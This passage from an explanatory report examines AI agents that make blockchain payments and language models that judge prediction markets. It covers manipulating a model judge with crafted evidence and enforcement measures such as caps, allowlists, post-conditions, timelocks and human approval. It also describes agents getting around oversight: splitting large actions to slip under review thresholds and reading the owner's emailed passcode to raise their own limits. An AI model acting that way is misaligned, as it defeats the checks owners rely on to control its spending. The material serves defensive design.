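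Wen and colleagues also tried to predict disputes from a market's rules, using 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Disputes seem to depend largely on what happens after trading begins, so a platform cannot rely on a model to identify in advance which markets will be disputed.

### A judge written into the market's rules

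Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who works with the research lab of the investment firm a16z, goes further than UMA. In a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*, he proposes letting a model decide the outcome itself. A market's creator would record the exact model version, the prompt and the permitted sources on the blockchain before trading starts. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would determine who gets paid.

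Such a judge could rule within minutes instead of days. Traders could inspect it before they bet, and nobody could change the rules halfway through. A model also owns no tokens, so it has no bet to protect, but the people around it may have one. A market's creator could choose a prompt that favours one side, and whoever runs the model could replace its answer. Evidence that the answer is the model's actual output deals with the second risk. Alves and colleagues list prediction-market judging among the uses of EigenAI.

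Hall accepts that models make mistakes but argues that traders can allow for them, so a judge "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable". This works on average, but the market then prices the expected ruling rather than the event itself. If a judge is wrong 17% of the time, a token on an event that has certainly happened is worth about 83 cents until the ruling. Traders who study the model's habits can predict its rulings more accurately and profit, partly at the expense of those who only know about the event.

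**Crafted evidence.** Someone can try to mislead the judge through its sources. Hall mentions a market on territory in Ukraine that depended on an online map, which somebody allegedly edited to change the outcome. He argues that planting stories in several major outlets is much harder than bribing a voter. But attackers can test articles on a fixed model with a public prompt, which they can't do with voters. If the weights are public too, they can try hundreds of drafts in private and publish only one that changes the answer. An appeal helps because people can ask where an article came from. Kota suggests that a planted source might fool only two of three models, so that the split vote would expose it, but did not test this.

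False evidence can also appear without an attacker. The Columbia Journalism Review found that AI-written timelines on Polymarket's own pages cited Associated Press articles that do not exist. A judge that searched the web could mistake such a timeline for news.

A company may withdraw a hosted AI model before it can judge a long-running prediction market, such as one on the 2028 election. Using a model with open weights avoids this problem, since anyone can keep a copy. The market's rules could also name a successor, but traders would then have to guess how two models would rule. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* adds that the judgments have to be reproducible. That requires saving the web pages the model read as well as its weights.

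A model has to interpret ambiguous words such as "suit" or "permanent", just as voters do. Traders can test a model on hypothetical cases before they bet, which they can't do with future voters, and this settles the cases they can foresee. In the market on Venezuela's presidential election, however, the rules pointed to both official information and credible reporting. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. A model can consistently favor one kind of source, but that gives the traders who lose no reason to think its answer is right.

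UMA's overseer compares the bot's answer with the market price, which is often a good way to notice a mistake. If a final judge did the same, its reasoning would be circular, because traders set the price by guessing how the judge will rule. In the minerals market, the price of "yes" rose to 100% even though there was no agreement, so a judge that trusted the price would have confirmed the error. The rules can exclude prices from the evidence, but news articles often quote them. Testers could check whether prices influence a model by showing it the same evidence with different prices.

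### Where a model with human appeal fits

Using a language model to make the first judgment is reasonable when the event has a clear end, several reliable sources report it, and the rules have only one sensible reading. Match results and uncontested elections usually meet these conditions. Markets on asset prices don't need a language model. Polymarket settles its short-term price markets by comparing two averages from a Chainlink data feed.

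Questions about companies, or about the exact words of a speech, need more caution because the evidence is often thin or hard to find. The model should be able to answer "too early" or "not enough evidence", in which case people should decide. Disputes over the meaning of a word, or over which government to believe, should go to people from the start, because the model has no special knowledge of what the traders meant.

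An appeal's reliability depends on who decides it. If a model had answered "too early" in the minerals market and someone had appealed to UMA's voters, the same whale could have voted on the appeal. Kalshi leaves unclear cases to a review committee, which gives traders someone to hold responsible but requires them to trust one company. In either system, judges should not vote on markets they have bet on, though on a blockchain a voter can hide a bet by placing it from a second account.

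## Limits on what a transaction may do

Models, committees and voters all get some questions wrong. A *policy*, a set of machine-enforced rules on which transactions an account may send, can limit the resulting losses without identifying the wrong answers. For example, a rule that caps payments at 100 dollars blocks a payment of 800 dollars to Ash, whether the model misread the invoice, a stranger tricked it, or the operator replaced it with a cheaper model. The rule still allows a mistaken payment of 95 dollars because it checks only the amount.

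### What the rules have to guarantee

Xia and colleagues call the required property *enforcement completeness*. If the policy 𝒫 denies agent *a* the transaction *t* in state *s*, the transaction must change nothing:

𝒫(*a*, *t*, *s*) = deny implies that δ(*s*, *t*) gives nothing

For a single transaction this is fairly easy. The account's code runs its checks and cancels everything if one of them fails. But the property also has to hold when an agent combines transactions that the policy permits one at a time, and the formula doesn't express that part. Combinations cause trouble in several ways:

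- Eight payments of 100 dollars add up to the 800 that the cap should have stopped. To deny the later ones, the policy needs a record of the earlier ones.
- An agent that wrongly believes a payment failed may sign it again. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (Shengwei You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 such pairs of signed payments. Checks that looked at each payment separately accepted all 30 pairs.
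- Some permitted steps let another party act later. The token function "approve" moves no money, but it gives a named spender the right to take a set amount and send it to anyone. When the spender does so, the account's policy never sees the transaction.

Policies often combine modules from different developers, which can also interfere with one another. Xia and colleagues cite an audit by the security firm Quantstamp of an account with *session keys*, temporary keys with limited rights. The spending limit worked only if the account's state stayed the same across several calls, and an agent could exploit this to drain the account. A check of this kind may compare each of eight payments with the same unused allowance of 100 dollars and approve them all. A second fault gave every session key the same permissions. According to the survey, there are no formal tools yet for proving that a combination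 of such modules is safe.

### Tools that look up the facts

A *typed tool* is the easiest protection to add, and it works before any rule applies. It accepts only certain kinds of input and fetches the rest itself. To pay Ash, the model supplies a name and a dollar amount. Ordinary code then finds the address in the address book, reads the balance from a node, and reads the token's number of decimal places from its contract. USDC has six, so 80 dollars becomes 80,000,000 units.

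This removes unit errors, which are easy to make because systems express money in different units. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, gives prices in cents, so an agent that reads a price of 8,000 as dollars would pay a hundred times too much. A percentage field would also have prevented the error in EVM-QuestBench where models sent 15 BNB instead of 15% of the balance.

A typed tool can't detect that the model wrote 800 instead of 80, or named Birch as the payee instead of Ash. If the invoice is machine-readable, the tool can take the invoice number as its input and read the amount and the payee from the document. It can also reject a second payment for the same invoice number. The model then chooses only which invoice to pay, so it has fewer chances to make something up.

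### Approved recipients

An *allowlist* is the set of addresses and contracts that an account may transact with. For a token payment, the code enforcing the allowlist has to check the payee in the transaction's data field, because the destination is the token's contract.

Allowlists work well against lookalike addresses. An attacker generates an address with the same first and last characters as Ash's and hopes that someone will copy it from the account's history. An allowlist catches the difference because code compares every character. In the tests reported in *Proof-Gated Signing*, an allowlist stopped all such payments, while a language model that reviewed transactions approved two out of five.

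Deciding who may add an address to the approved list is difficult. If a payee moves to a new address, a strict list blocks payment of an honest invoice. But if the agent can add addresses it reads in invoices, anyone who can forge an invoice can get an address onto the list. A check can fail in the same way when the payee supplies the data it relies on. In x402, a protocol in which a website quotes a price and the agent returns a signed payment, a service checks the payment against the merchant's own request. If that request contains a lookalike address, a payment to that address passes the check.

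### Caps on amounts

A list of payees doesn't prevent Ash from receiving 800 dollars, so the account also needs limits on amounts. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' payments, checks each request against a maximum per transfer, a minimum remaining balance, and rolling totals for the day, week and month. The totals include money reserved for other outstanding payments. Otherwise, the protocol would check each of ten simultaneous requests against the whole unused budget.

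A rolling total counts what an agent has spent in the previous 24 hours. A cap that resets at midnight is easier to program, but it lets the agent spend a full day's allowance at 23:59 and another two minutes later. Under a cap that resets, a permission allows at most *p* · *n*, where *p* is the amount per period and *n* is the number of periods the permission overlaps. A permission that runs for 24 hours from noon overlaps two calendar days, so it allows up to twice the daily cap.

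### Keys with limits

A limit in the agent's own software fails if someone else gets the account's key or the software skips the check. The alternative is a *smart account*, whose code decides which signed requests to accept. The owner keeps the main key and gives the agent a lesser one. Several Ethereum standards deal with this, at different stages of approval according to Xia and colleagues:

| Standard | What it provides | Status |
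|---|---|---|
| ERC-4337 | Accounts that are contracts and check requests by their own rules | Review |
| EIP-7702 | A way for an ordinary account to adopt such code | Final |
| ERC-7710 | Delegation of limited authority to another party | Draft |
| ERC-7715 | A way for an application to ask a wallet for permissions | Draft |

ERC-7710 is still a draft standard, but x402 already accepts payments through it. Smart accounts bring risks of their own, since faulty code can give a thief access to the account. Xia and colleagues cite evaluations that found weaknesses in 10.2% of wallet contracts on average.

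The limits have to apply when the money moves. Suppose the owner wants to pay Ash 80 dollars by Friday, and the wallet signs a *permit*, a message that grants the same right as "approve". It names Ash's address, 80 USDC and a deadline of Friday, so every visible field matches the owner's wishes. But the deadline applies only to submitting the permit. Once it is submitted, whoever controls Ash's key can take the money at any time and send it anywhere. In a test by You and colleagues, 285.09 USDC left an account in this way 30 days after the owner's time limit had passed.

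The proposed remedy is to judge a signed message by every sequence of transfers that anyone holding it could cause. Every sequence must stay within the chain, token, payees, total and time window the owner chose. Permits and ordinary approvals fail this test whatever their fields contain, because the spender picks the recipient. An ERC-3009 authorization can pass because it fixes the recipient, the amount and the period in which the transfer can happen.

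You et al. built a checker, Closure, around this test and tried it on 2,130 generated messages. Closure rejected all 1,680 that allowed a forbidden transfer and accepted the other 450. Two common checks, one that inspects the visible fields and expiry date and one that compares addresses against a list, both accepted 265 of the bad messages. The team wrote the checker and most of the attacks, but a separate program that generated its own attacks found no violation in anything Closure had accepted. The 265 cases show that the common checks can miss forbidden transfers, but because the team chose the mix of errors, they don't measure how often real agents make such errors.

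### Two examples of wallet controls

Circle, which issues USDC, offers wallets for agents. *I-HITL* (2026) reports that the owner can cap how much USDC the agent moves per transaction, day, week or month. Circle's documentation also mentions "address allowlists and blocklists". A change to these limits takes effect only after someone enters a one-time passcode emailed to the owner.

MetaMask's delegation contracts use separate small contracts, called enforcers, for each limit. A manager contract calls the enforcers before and after each action, and any of them can cancel it. For the payment to Ash, an owner could combine four:

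| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Amount | 80 USDC in total, through "transfer" only |
| Payee | Ash's address |
| Time | Before the end of Friday |
| Number of calls | One |

Someone who stole this permission could only use it to pay Ash 80 dollars. For a regular supplier, the owner could replace the fixed total with an amount per period. Leaving out a limit can be dangerous, because a delegation starts with full authority and each enforcer only narrows it. If the owner sets the payee but neither the amount nor the permitted function, the agent can call "approve" instead of "transfer". Ash would then have a lasting right to take money from the account and send it to anyone.

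### Simulation before signing

Before signing a transaction, a wallet can run it on a copy of the current chain and show the result. For Ash's invoice, the preview should show 80 dollars leaving the account and arriving at Ash's address. If a person or a rule compares the preview with the invoice, a misplaced decimal point is easy to spot. A preview of a permit shows no balance change, because the permit only allows a later transfer.

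The chain can also change between the preview and the real execution. *WalletProbe* (2025) found this weakness in all ten of the browser wallets and wallet add-ons that offered simulation at the time. Their simulations could not account for a transaction that someone else would place earlier in the same block. *Proof-Gated Signing* calls such changes *state drift* and tested several kinds. In one, an attacker owns an exchange contract whose code can be replaced. The contract works normally during the simulation, but before the transaction runs, the attacker swaps in code that takes the money.

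A simulation that shows no problem can make this worse. A language model reviewing five of these transactions approved two without a simulation and all five with one. The sample is tiny, but the result is plausible because the simulation was accurate when the model saw it.

### Post-conditions

A *post-condition* is a test of the state after execution that cancels the transaction if it fails. For Ash's payment, the wallet can require that:

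- the account loses no more than 80 dollars;
- Ash's address gains at least 80 dollars;
- no other balance that the wallet tracks falls;
- nobody gains a new right to spend from the account.

The payment and these tests run inside one transaction, so nobody can change anything in between. The second test matters for tokens that charge a fee on transfers. In one attack, the token's owner raised the fee after the simulation. The wallet sent the expected amount, but the payee received 10% to 70% of it, and only the check on the payee's balance detected the shortfall.

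Trades need a rule about value. The system in *Proof-Gated Signing* compares the loss *L* with the outflow *V*:

*L* ≤ 0.03 · *V* + $25

*V* is the value of everything that leaves the wallet, apart from payments to approved payees. *L* is *V* minus the value of what comes in. In the earlier example of a pool with 100 ETH, an agent sold 10 ETH worth $20,000 and received about $18,180. The loss is about $1,820 and the limit is $625, so the wallet rejects the trade, even if the exchange and the tokens are on the allowlist. Before the transaction is signed, a solver program checks that every result the post-conditions allow also satisfies this rule at all prices within 0.5% of the quoted ones.

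This value rule does not prevent overpayments. If the agent pays Ash 800 dollars, the whole amount counts as a payment to an approved payee, so *L* and *V* are both zero. The post-conditions come from the simulated transaction, so they would ensure that Ash receives all 800. Preventing the error requires a cap on payments to Ash or a comparison with the invoice.

### Intents and solvers

With an *intent*, the agent specifies a result and leaves the steps to others. For example, it might sign the statement "Ash receives at least 80 USDC by Friday, and my account gives up at most 0.041 ETH." Programs called solvers compete to achieve this, perhaps by selling the ETH on one exchange and forwarding the USDC. The model no longer has to choose exchanges or encode function calls, which caused many failures in the tests described earlier. A one-line result is also easier for an owner to check than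 a transaction's data field.

The contract that settles the intent can use post-conditions to check simple results, such as these amounts. Solvers can still choose any result within the limits. At $2,000 per ETH, 0.041 ETH is worth $82, so up to $2 may go to fees and the solver's profit, and competition among solvers has to keep that share down. Xia and colleagues found that all four of the Ethereum intent standards they reviewed were drafts, and that none provides a cryptographic proof that the solver fulfilled the intent. If the model mistakenly writes $800 in the intent, even an honest solver will deliver $800.

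### The Lobstar Wilde transfer with caps

Suppose Lobstar Wilde's account had allowed at most $500 per transfer and $1,000 per day. (The agent was on Solana, which has its own account rules, but the arithmetic is the same.) At about 0.84 cents per token, the price behind the $441,000 estimate, $500 covers some 59,000 tokens. The limits would have blocked the transfer of 52 million tokens but allowed the gift of about $300 that the agent intended.

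A confused agent can still lose $1,000 a day. If it makes the same kind of mistake every day and nobody notices for 30 days, the loss is

30 · $1,000 = $30,000

or $31,000 if the cap resets at midnight and the 30 days start at noon, because they then touch 31 calendar days. That is only about 7% of the paper value of the real transfer. But the real recipient got only around $40,000 for the tokens. Someone who received $1,000 worth each day could sell at close to the full price if the market recovered in between. In cash terms, the slow loss could therefore reach three quarters of the sudden one. A daily cap gives the owner time to notice a problem, and the total loss depends on how much of that time passes.

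A dollar cap on LOBSTAR also requires an oracle to supply the token's price. At the price behind the lowest estimate of the loss, the same $500 would cover about 105,000 tokens. The full transfer was about 880 times the cap, so a price feed that reported a thousandth of the real price would have let it through. A cap that counts only USDC would not have blocked the transfer, because no USDC moved.

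Some rules work without knowing a token's price. The owner could cap the number of tokens per transfer, or use a minimum-balance check like AESP's, which would have stopped an agent from sending every token it had. The system in *Proof-Gated Signing* refuses to move tokens it has no price for, which is safer but would also have prevented Lobstar Wilde from giving tokens away at all.

### Results of tests

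*Proof-Gated Signing* compares several of these defences on 260 scripted cases. In 140 of them, an attacker would profit or take over a contract if nothing stopped the transaction.

| Defence | Harmful cases stopped, of 140 | Harmless cases completed, of 120 | Value that attackers took |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
| Allowlist | 100 | 100 | $558,000 |
| Simulation and value rules | 81 | 117 | $855,000 |
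| The same, plus post-conditions | 131 | 117 | $42,000 |

The allowlist refused honest transactions with contracts that were not on it. Simulation missed all 50 cases in which the chain changed before execution, while post-conditions kept the attacker from profiting in any of them. The extra checks used about 41,000 units of gas. With ETH at $2,000, that would cost roughly $16, a fifth of Ash's invoice, at 200 gwei per unit, or about eight cents at 1 gwei.

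All nine failures of the full system came from one attack, another case of individually permitted steps adding up to harm. An exchange took about 1.8% of each trade, which was within the 3% rule, and the agent traded with it 20 to 30 times. A $5,000 budget for losses per session kept the attacker's profit below $4,800, but the budget would reset with each new session.

One researcher designed both the system and the cases, so the rates apply to these attacks and not to attacks in general. The rates are also little evidence about hallucinated actions, because the test counts a case as harmful only if an attacker gains, someone destroys money, or a contract changes owner. Paying Birch instead of Ash, or paying Ash ten times too much, would not count. Caps and allowlists should limit such errors for the reasons above, but none of these results measures how much.

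### Policies written by a model

Owners usually state their rules in ordinary language. A model can turn these rules into code, but it can also hallucinate a rule, which the account will then enforce on every transaction.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model read the customer service policies of an airline and a shop and propose rules for blocking an agent's tool calls. Ordinary code had to repair or reject 37% of the proposed rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop because they had structural faults. One policy said that the agent must identify the customer before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the tools that identify customers.

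After these repairs, the rules reduced the share of the airline agent's actions that changed something and broke policy from 66.3% of such changes to 2.6%. For the shop, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The airline agent's compliant actions fell only from 119 to 113, so the improvement did not come from blocking everything.

In a simulated bank, the rules let the agent pay only people whom the user had named or who appeared in past transactions. They stopped every payment to an attacker's account, but also blocked an honest bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, as it would if Ash sent a first invoice. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the rules and 79.2% without them. In 8 of 288 attack cases, the agent sent the money to a familiar but wrong payee, which the policy permitted, just as Ash's owner's policy permits a payment to Birch.

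People notice that a rule is too strict when it blocks legitimate work. Yu and colleagues also look for such rules in advance by replaying old, successful tasks against the new rules, and found one that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to a tool. Rules that are too loose are harder to notice because they cause no complaints. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the enforcement software gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests, yet 98 of the 715 permissions allowed more than the original text because the software dropped conditions such as a registration deadline. The remedy was to withhold the conditional permissions and leave them to a separate check.

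Formal tools can find rules that allow too much if someone writes down what must never happen. *RAISE* (2026) gives the example of a policy with two rules for company payments. One allows finance managers to pay approved invoices during business hours. The other allows them to pay from the company's network, without restricting the hours. Each rule looks reasonable, but together they permit a payment at midnight. A verifier finds this case automatically, but only because someone has separately specified that no payment may happen outside business hours.

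### A proof before every action

Some proposals go further and require a machine-checked proof that each action complies with the rules. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) describes such a system for banks and brokers. A model translates written policies into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. When an agent proposes a trade, the system blocks it unless Lean can prove that it satisfies the translated policy. Rashie claims "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" but reports no tests. The quoted speed of five microseconds per check comes from Cedar, Amazon's access-control language.

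Rashie acknowledges that the translation is the main weakness. One of the paper's examples, "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital," may refer to each trade or to all of a day's trades together. With $1 million of capital, an agent could make eight trades of $90,000 under the first reading but only one under the second. Lean would produce valid proofs for either translation. The proof also depends on the figure for available capital, which other software has to supply.

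*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) states the limits of such proofs more carefully. An authority publishes a rule as a test φ that a computer can always decide. An output *y* complies for a signed input *x* if φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. Before anyone acts on the output, the user checks a proof of compliance and records a commitment to it, along with the rule and the time, on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The paper treats false inputs and badly written rules as separate problems.

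For Ash's invoice, φ could require the payment to match the amount and the payee on the signed document. If the model writes 800 for 80, no valid proof exists and the payment does not go through. A proof of inference would still be valid despite this mistake. But a few lines of code can check a rule this simple. A formal proof is more useful when the rule is long, such as a tax calculation, or when an auditor needs evidence later.

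### Tight limits and who sets them

Suppose the owner's firm pays 40 bills a month, all below 100 dollars except for rent of 2,000 dollars. A general cap of 100 dollars blocks the rent, while a cap of 2,000 dollars lets the agent pay Ash 800 dollars. Separate caps for each payee solve this, but the owner then has more rules to maintain. The effect of each cap also depends on how the system combines policies. In AESP, a payment goes through if any active policy allows it, so a forgotten emergency policy with a cap of 5,000 dollars would override the 100-dollar cap for Ash. If no policy allows the payment, the system refers it to a person.

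Trading agents are harder to limit, since ordinary costs use up the same budget as mistakes. *Proof-Gated Signing* ran 200 random, honest transactions in five sessions. The wallet completed 183 when pool prices stayed close to its oracle's prices, but only 155 when the two drifted apart, because honest trades then looked like losses. A larger loss budget would have let more honest trades through, but it would also have let the slow-draining exchange take more.

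*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests putting fixed limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved payees, as close to the wallet as possible. Judging whether a purchase makes sense for the business often has to happen outside the blockchain. To set a daily cap, an owner can take the largest loss the business could bear between account reviews and divide it by the number of days between them. If that loss is 1,000 dollars and reviews are weekly, the cap should be about 140 dollars a day, however reliable the model seems.

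The owner of a private account sets its limits and is responsible for them. In a shared contract, the developers or a vote usually determine the limits, so people should check them before depositing money. In both cases, the agent must not be able to raise its own limits. Circle's emailed passcode prevents this only if the agent cannot read the owner's email, and *I-HITL* notes that personal agents often can. A separate key that the agent's software cannot reach would be safer.

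## Delay, reversal and choosing checks by the value at stake

A daily cap gives the owner time to notice a mistake before the loss grows. Other designs delay a transaction or let someone return the money afterwards. All of these checks cost something, and for a small payment the cost can easily exceed the loss they prevent.

### Holding a payment back

A *timelock* is contract code that makes a transaction wait after it is announced before it can execute. During the wait, anyone can read the transaction, and the holder of a separate key can cancel it. If an agent queues a payment of 800 dollars to Ash, the owner has time to compare the amount with the invoice. The delay helps only if somebody checks the transaction before it executes. An owner who checks the account once a day will see every payment that waits 24 hours, but has only a 25% chance of catching one that waits six hours.

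| Design | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Timelock | Every transaction waits for a set period before it runs | Urgent transactions wait too |
| Cancellable transfer | The payee can collect only after a waiting period, and the sender can cancel until then | A shop can't ship the goods until the period ends |
| Escrow | A contract holds the money until the buyer, a judge or an automatic test confirms a condition | The money sits idle, and somebody has to settle disputes |
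| Withdrawal rate limit | A shared contract pays out at most a set amount per day | Honest users queue in a rush, and an attacker can use up the allowance to block them |
| Human approval | A person confirms every payment above a threshold | The person's time and attention |

A firm that pays a contractor $50,000 from its treasury, with the invoice due in two weeks, loses nothing by waiting two days, but a delay in repaying a blockchain loan can lose the owner money. Suppose the owner borrows $15,000 against 10 ETH worth $20,000, and the lending contract requires the debt to stay below 80% of the collateral's value. If ETH falls from $2,000 to $1,875, anyone may *liquidate* the loan, which means repaying part of it and taking collateral worth slightly more. With a 5% bonus, someone who repays $7,500 takes ETH worth $7,875, and the owner loses $375. An agent could prevent this by repaying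 $2,000 early, which lowers the liquidation price to $1,625, but if the repayment has to wait a day, the loan may be liquidated first.

Lenders can't wait either, because collateral may fall below the debt while a liquidation sits in a queue. Owners can avoid the delay for urgent, low-risk actions by approving them in advance, such as repaying their own loan up to a limit. The delay can then apply to changes that give the agent more power, such as a new payee or a higher cap.

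A timelock also delays repairs. In September 2021, a faulty update to the lending protocol Compound made it hand out far too many reward tokens, with roughly $80 million at risk. Nobody could switch off the payouts, and the correction had to go through a seven-day governance process.

### How carefully people review requests

Human approval depends on attention, and a reliable agent gives its owner very little practice at spotting errors. If the agent pays 40 bills a month and makes one harmful error in 10,000 payments, the owner would see a bad payment about once every 21 years, after approving thousands of good ones.

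The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings about website certificates, which are often false alarms, but fewer than a quarter of those about malware and phishing. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder from their clinic's record system with each additional one in the same visit. So people do react to warnings, but less so when warnings are frequent or usually wrong.

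Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything if nearly every request were fine, so this rate doesn't show that users are careless. A better test would be to plant false payments among real ones and count how many the owners stop. Nobody seems to have published such a test for wallets. Until someone does, it is safer to ask owners for approval rarely and to make each request harder to approve by reflex, for example by having the owner type in the amount from the invoice.

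### Reversing a final transaction

In 2022 Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford proposed ERC-20R and ERC-721R, tokens with a built-in dispute period. A victim of theft would post a deposit and evidence, and a panel of judges would decide whether to freeze the disputed tokens. After a longer hearing, the judges would return the tokens to the victim or unfreeze them. If the thief had already passed the tokens on, the contract would trace and freeze them in the later accounts.

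Such tokens shift the risk to whoever receives them. An exchange that accepts tokens within the dispute period may lose them later, so it has reason to refuse them or pay less for them. The design also handles theft better than hallucinated actions. The owner's agent signed the payment to Birch, so the judges would need a rule for mistakes. Buyers who simply regretted a purchase would also try to use that rule.

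Companies that issue dollar tokens already have some of this power. Circle can block an address from moving USDC, and its president said in September 2025 that the company was considering whether some payments could be reversible.

A chain's validators can also act together to freeze and move stolen money. On 22 May 2025, an attacker exploited a faulty overflow check in Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and took about $223 million. The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators froze the remaining $162 million or so by refusing all transactions from the attacker's addresses. A week later, validators with about 90% of the stake voted for a software change that moved the frozen money to a jointly controlled wallet without the attacker's signature.

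The freeze saved almost three quarters of the money. The objection is that whoever can reverse a theft can also censor anyone else. A Sui transaction needs approval from validators with more than two thirds of the stake, so validators with one third can block any address they choose. A government that wants to stop payments to a political group now knows that the validators can coordinate within hours. Defenders can reply that validators on any chain could do this if enough of them agreed. They can also argue that a vote at least makes the decision public, but here the validators froze the money days before the vote.

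The power is little help to the owner who pays Ash, because validators will not coordinate over a $720 mistake, or even over the roughly $40,000 that the recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens got for them.

### When a check pays for itself

Let *V* be the amount the owner would lose if an action is wrong, *p* the probability of a harmful error, *c* the share of such errors that a check catches, and *k* the price of the check. The check saves *p* · *c* · *V* on average, so it pays for itself if

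*V* > *k* / (*p* · *c*)

The following numbers are illustrative. With one harmful error in 10,000 actions, a check that costs $5 and catches 90% of errors pays for itself above $5/0.00009, or about $55,600 per action. The result is very sensitive to the error rate:

| Harmful errors | The $5 check pays above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $556 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,560 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $55,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $556,000 |

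If one in 10,000 payments of $80 is wrong, a check that catches 90% of the errors is worth at most 0.7 cents per payment. Comparing the payment with the invoice using a few lines of code costs less than that, but having a person review it costs more.

Different checks also catch different errors. Suppose 90% of harmful errors are the model's own mistakes and 10% come from an operator who tampers with the output. A perfect proof of inference would catch only the tampering. At a price of $5, it would pay for itself only when more than $500,000 is at stake, although current proofs can cost much less than $5.

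Delay also costs the owner interest if the check holds the money idle, as in escrow. If the owner could have earned 5% a year, a two-hour wait raises the break-even point from $55,600 to about $63,600. A wait of more than about 16 hours costs more than the check saves at any amount, because the lost interest and the savings both grow with *V*. An owner who keeps earning interest until the payment leaves doesn't bear this cost. For the loan described above, the cost of waiting depends on the market. If there is a 10% chance that ETH falls below the danger point during the wait, the expected cost is $37.50, more than seven times the price of the check.

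False alarms cost money too. If the check blocks one good payment in 100 and each false alarm takes $20 of work to sort out, that adds an average of 20 cents per action.

An owner can measure prices and delays. The other inputs are mostly unknown:

- the rate of harmful errors for deployed agents
- the share of hallucinated actions that each check catches
- how often different kinds of checks, such as a simulation and a human reviewer, miss the same error

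A cautious owner can use an upper limit for *p* instead of a guess. After 300 payments without an error, rates of up to 1% remain possible, so the owner would apply the $5 check to every payment above $556. Under the rule, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million counts the same as a certain loss of $100. If losing $1 million would bankrupt a firm, that risk is much worse than losing $100, so the firm should check payments well below the break-even point.

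### Two checks that miss the same error

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 10% do, and the second check adds nothing. In between, with a correlation of φ, the share is

0.01 + 0.09φ

Kohli found a correlation of 0.39 between different models' errors, which would give 4.5%. The correlation may be higher or lower for other kinds of checks.

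A second check has fewer errors left to catch, so it is worth its cost only for larger payments. In the example above, a second independent check costing $5 prevents a further 9% of errors and is worth its cost for payments above about $556,000. If the two checks' misses are correlated at φ = 0.39, the second prevents only 5.5%, and the threshold rises to about $910,000.

Human reviewers can also fail together. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ETH from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to sign transactions. The thieves had altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions, so all of them saw a routine transfer while approving a change that handed over control of the wallet. Adding more signers who used the same page wouldn't have helped, but one signer who decoded the transaction on a separate device might have caught the change.

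### Stronger checks for riskier actions

A protocol can apply the same reasoning automatically and choose a check for each request. Virani (2026), in *AZR*, proposes a system that gives every request to a model a risk score:

*R* = 0.41*V* + 0.29*A* + 0.30*D*

Here *V* is the money at stake as a share of a set maximum, *A* measures how untrusted the operator and its hardware are, and *D* measures how private the data is. All three range from 0 to 1. When the score is below 0.30, the operator supplies only a hardware attestation. At 0.30 and above, challengers can also dispute the output, and at 0.70 and above, the operator must add a cryptographic proof.

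The idea is sensible, but these weights produce odd results. Take a maximum of $100,000, in line with the paper's example of a liquidation:

| Request | *V* | *A* | *D* | Score | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 liquidation, public data, fully trusted operator | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | Attestation and disputes |
| The same with a half-trusted operator | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.555 | Attestation and disputes |
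| The same with a completely untrusted operator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | All three |

A decision about the largest possible sum gets a proof only if the operator is as untrustworthy as the scale allows or the data is private. Public data lowers the score, even though privacy has no bearing on whether the output is faithful. Using the highest of the three values would avoid this, but Virani leaves that option for later because it is harder to calibrate. The weights come from 10,000 synthetic requests labelled by the same policy that defines the score, which Virani acknowledges is circular.

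The paper also overstates its savings. It reports an average cost of 103,000 gas per request, 61% less than proving everything. But its own tier prices average 136,000 gas, and its batching formula adds to that figure, so the saving is at most 49%.

The riskiest requests also raise a timing problem. Virani's design relies on the attestation to return an answer immediately and supplies the proof later. The paper estimates a delay of 48 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters, but this appears to be an average over all requests, only a fifth of which get a proof. Its estimate for a single proof is four hours. Newer systems are much faster, but a contract handling a liquidation must still either act before the proof arrives, when an error can no longer be stopped, or wait for the proof and risk a change in price.

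Virani's error estimates depend heavily on failures being independent. If *h* is the chance that someone breaks the hardware, and three challengers are each online 99% of the time, the chance that a false output passes both checks is *h* · 0.01³, or a millionth of *h*. The paper notes that this chance returns to *h* if an attacker who breaks the hardware also silences the challengers. The smaller figure also assumes that challengers who are online re-run the model, which the verifier's dilemma gives reason to doubt.

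### Splitting a large action into small ones

With any threshold, an agent may try to avoid the stricter check by splitting a large request into smaller ones. In Virani's system, the $100,000 liquidation with a trusted operator scores 0.41, but two liquidations of $50,000 score 0.205 each and need only an attestation. The required deposit is proportional to the score, so the two smaller liquidations together require the same deposit as the large one. Virani lists requests split across several accounts as an open problem.

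An agent can also avoid human review by splitting a transaction into smaller ones. If payments above $1,000 need approval, it can send ten of $950. It may have no bad intent, since a trader who sells a large holding in small batches gets a better price. But if all the batches rest on one mistake, such as a misread balance, the loss is their combined value.

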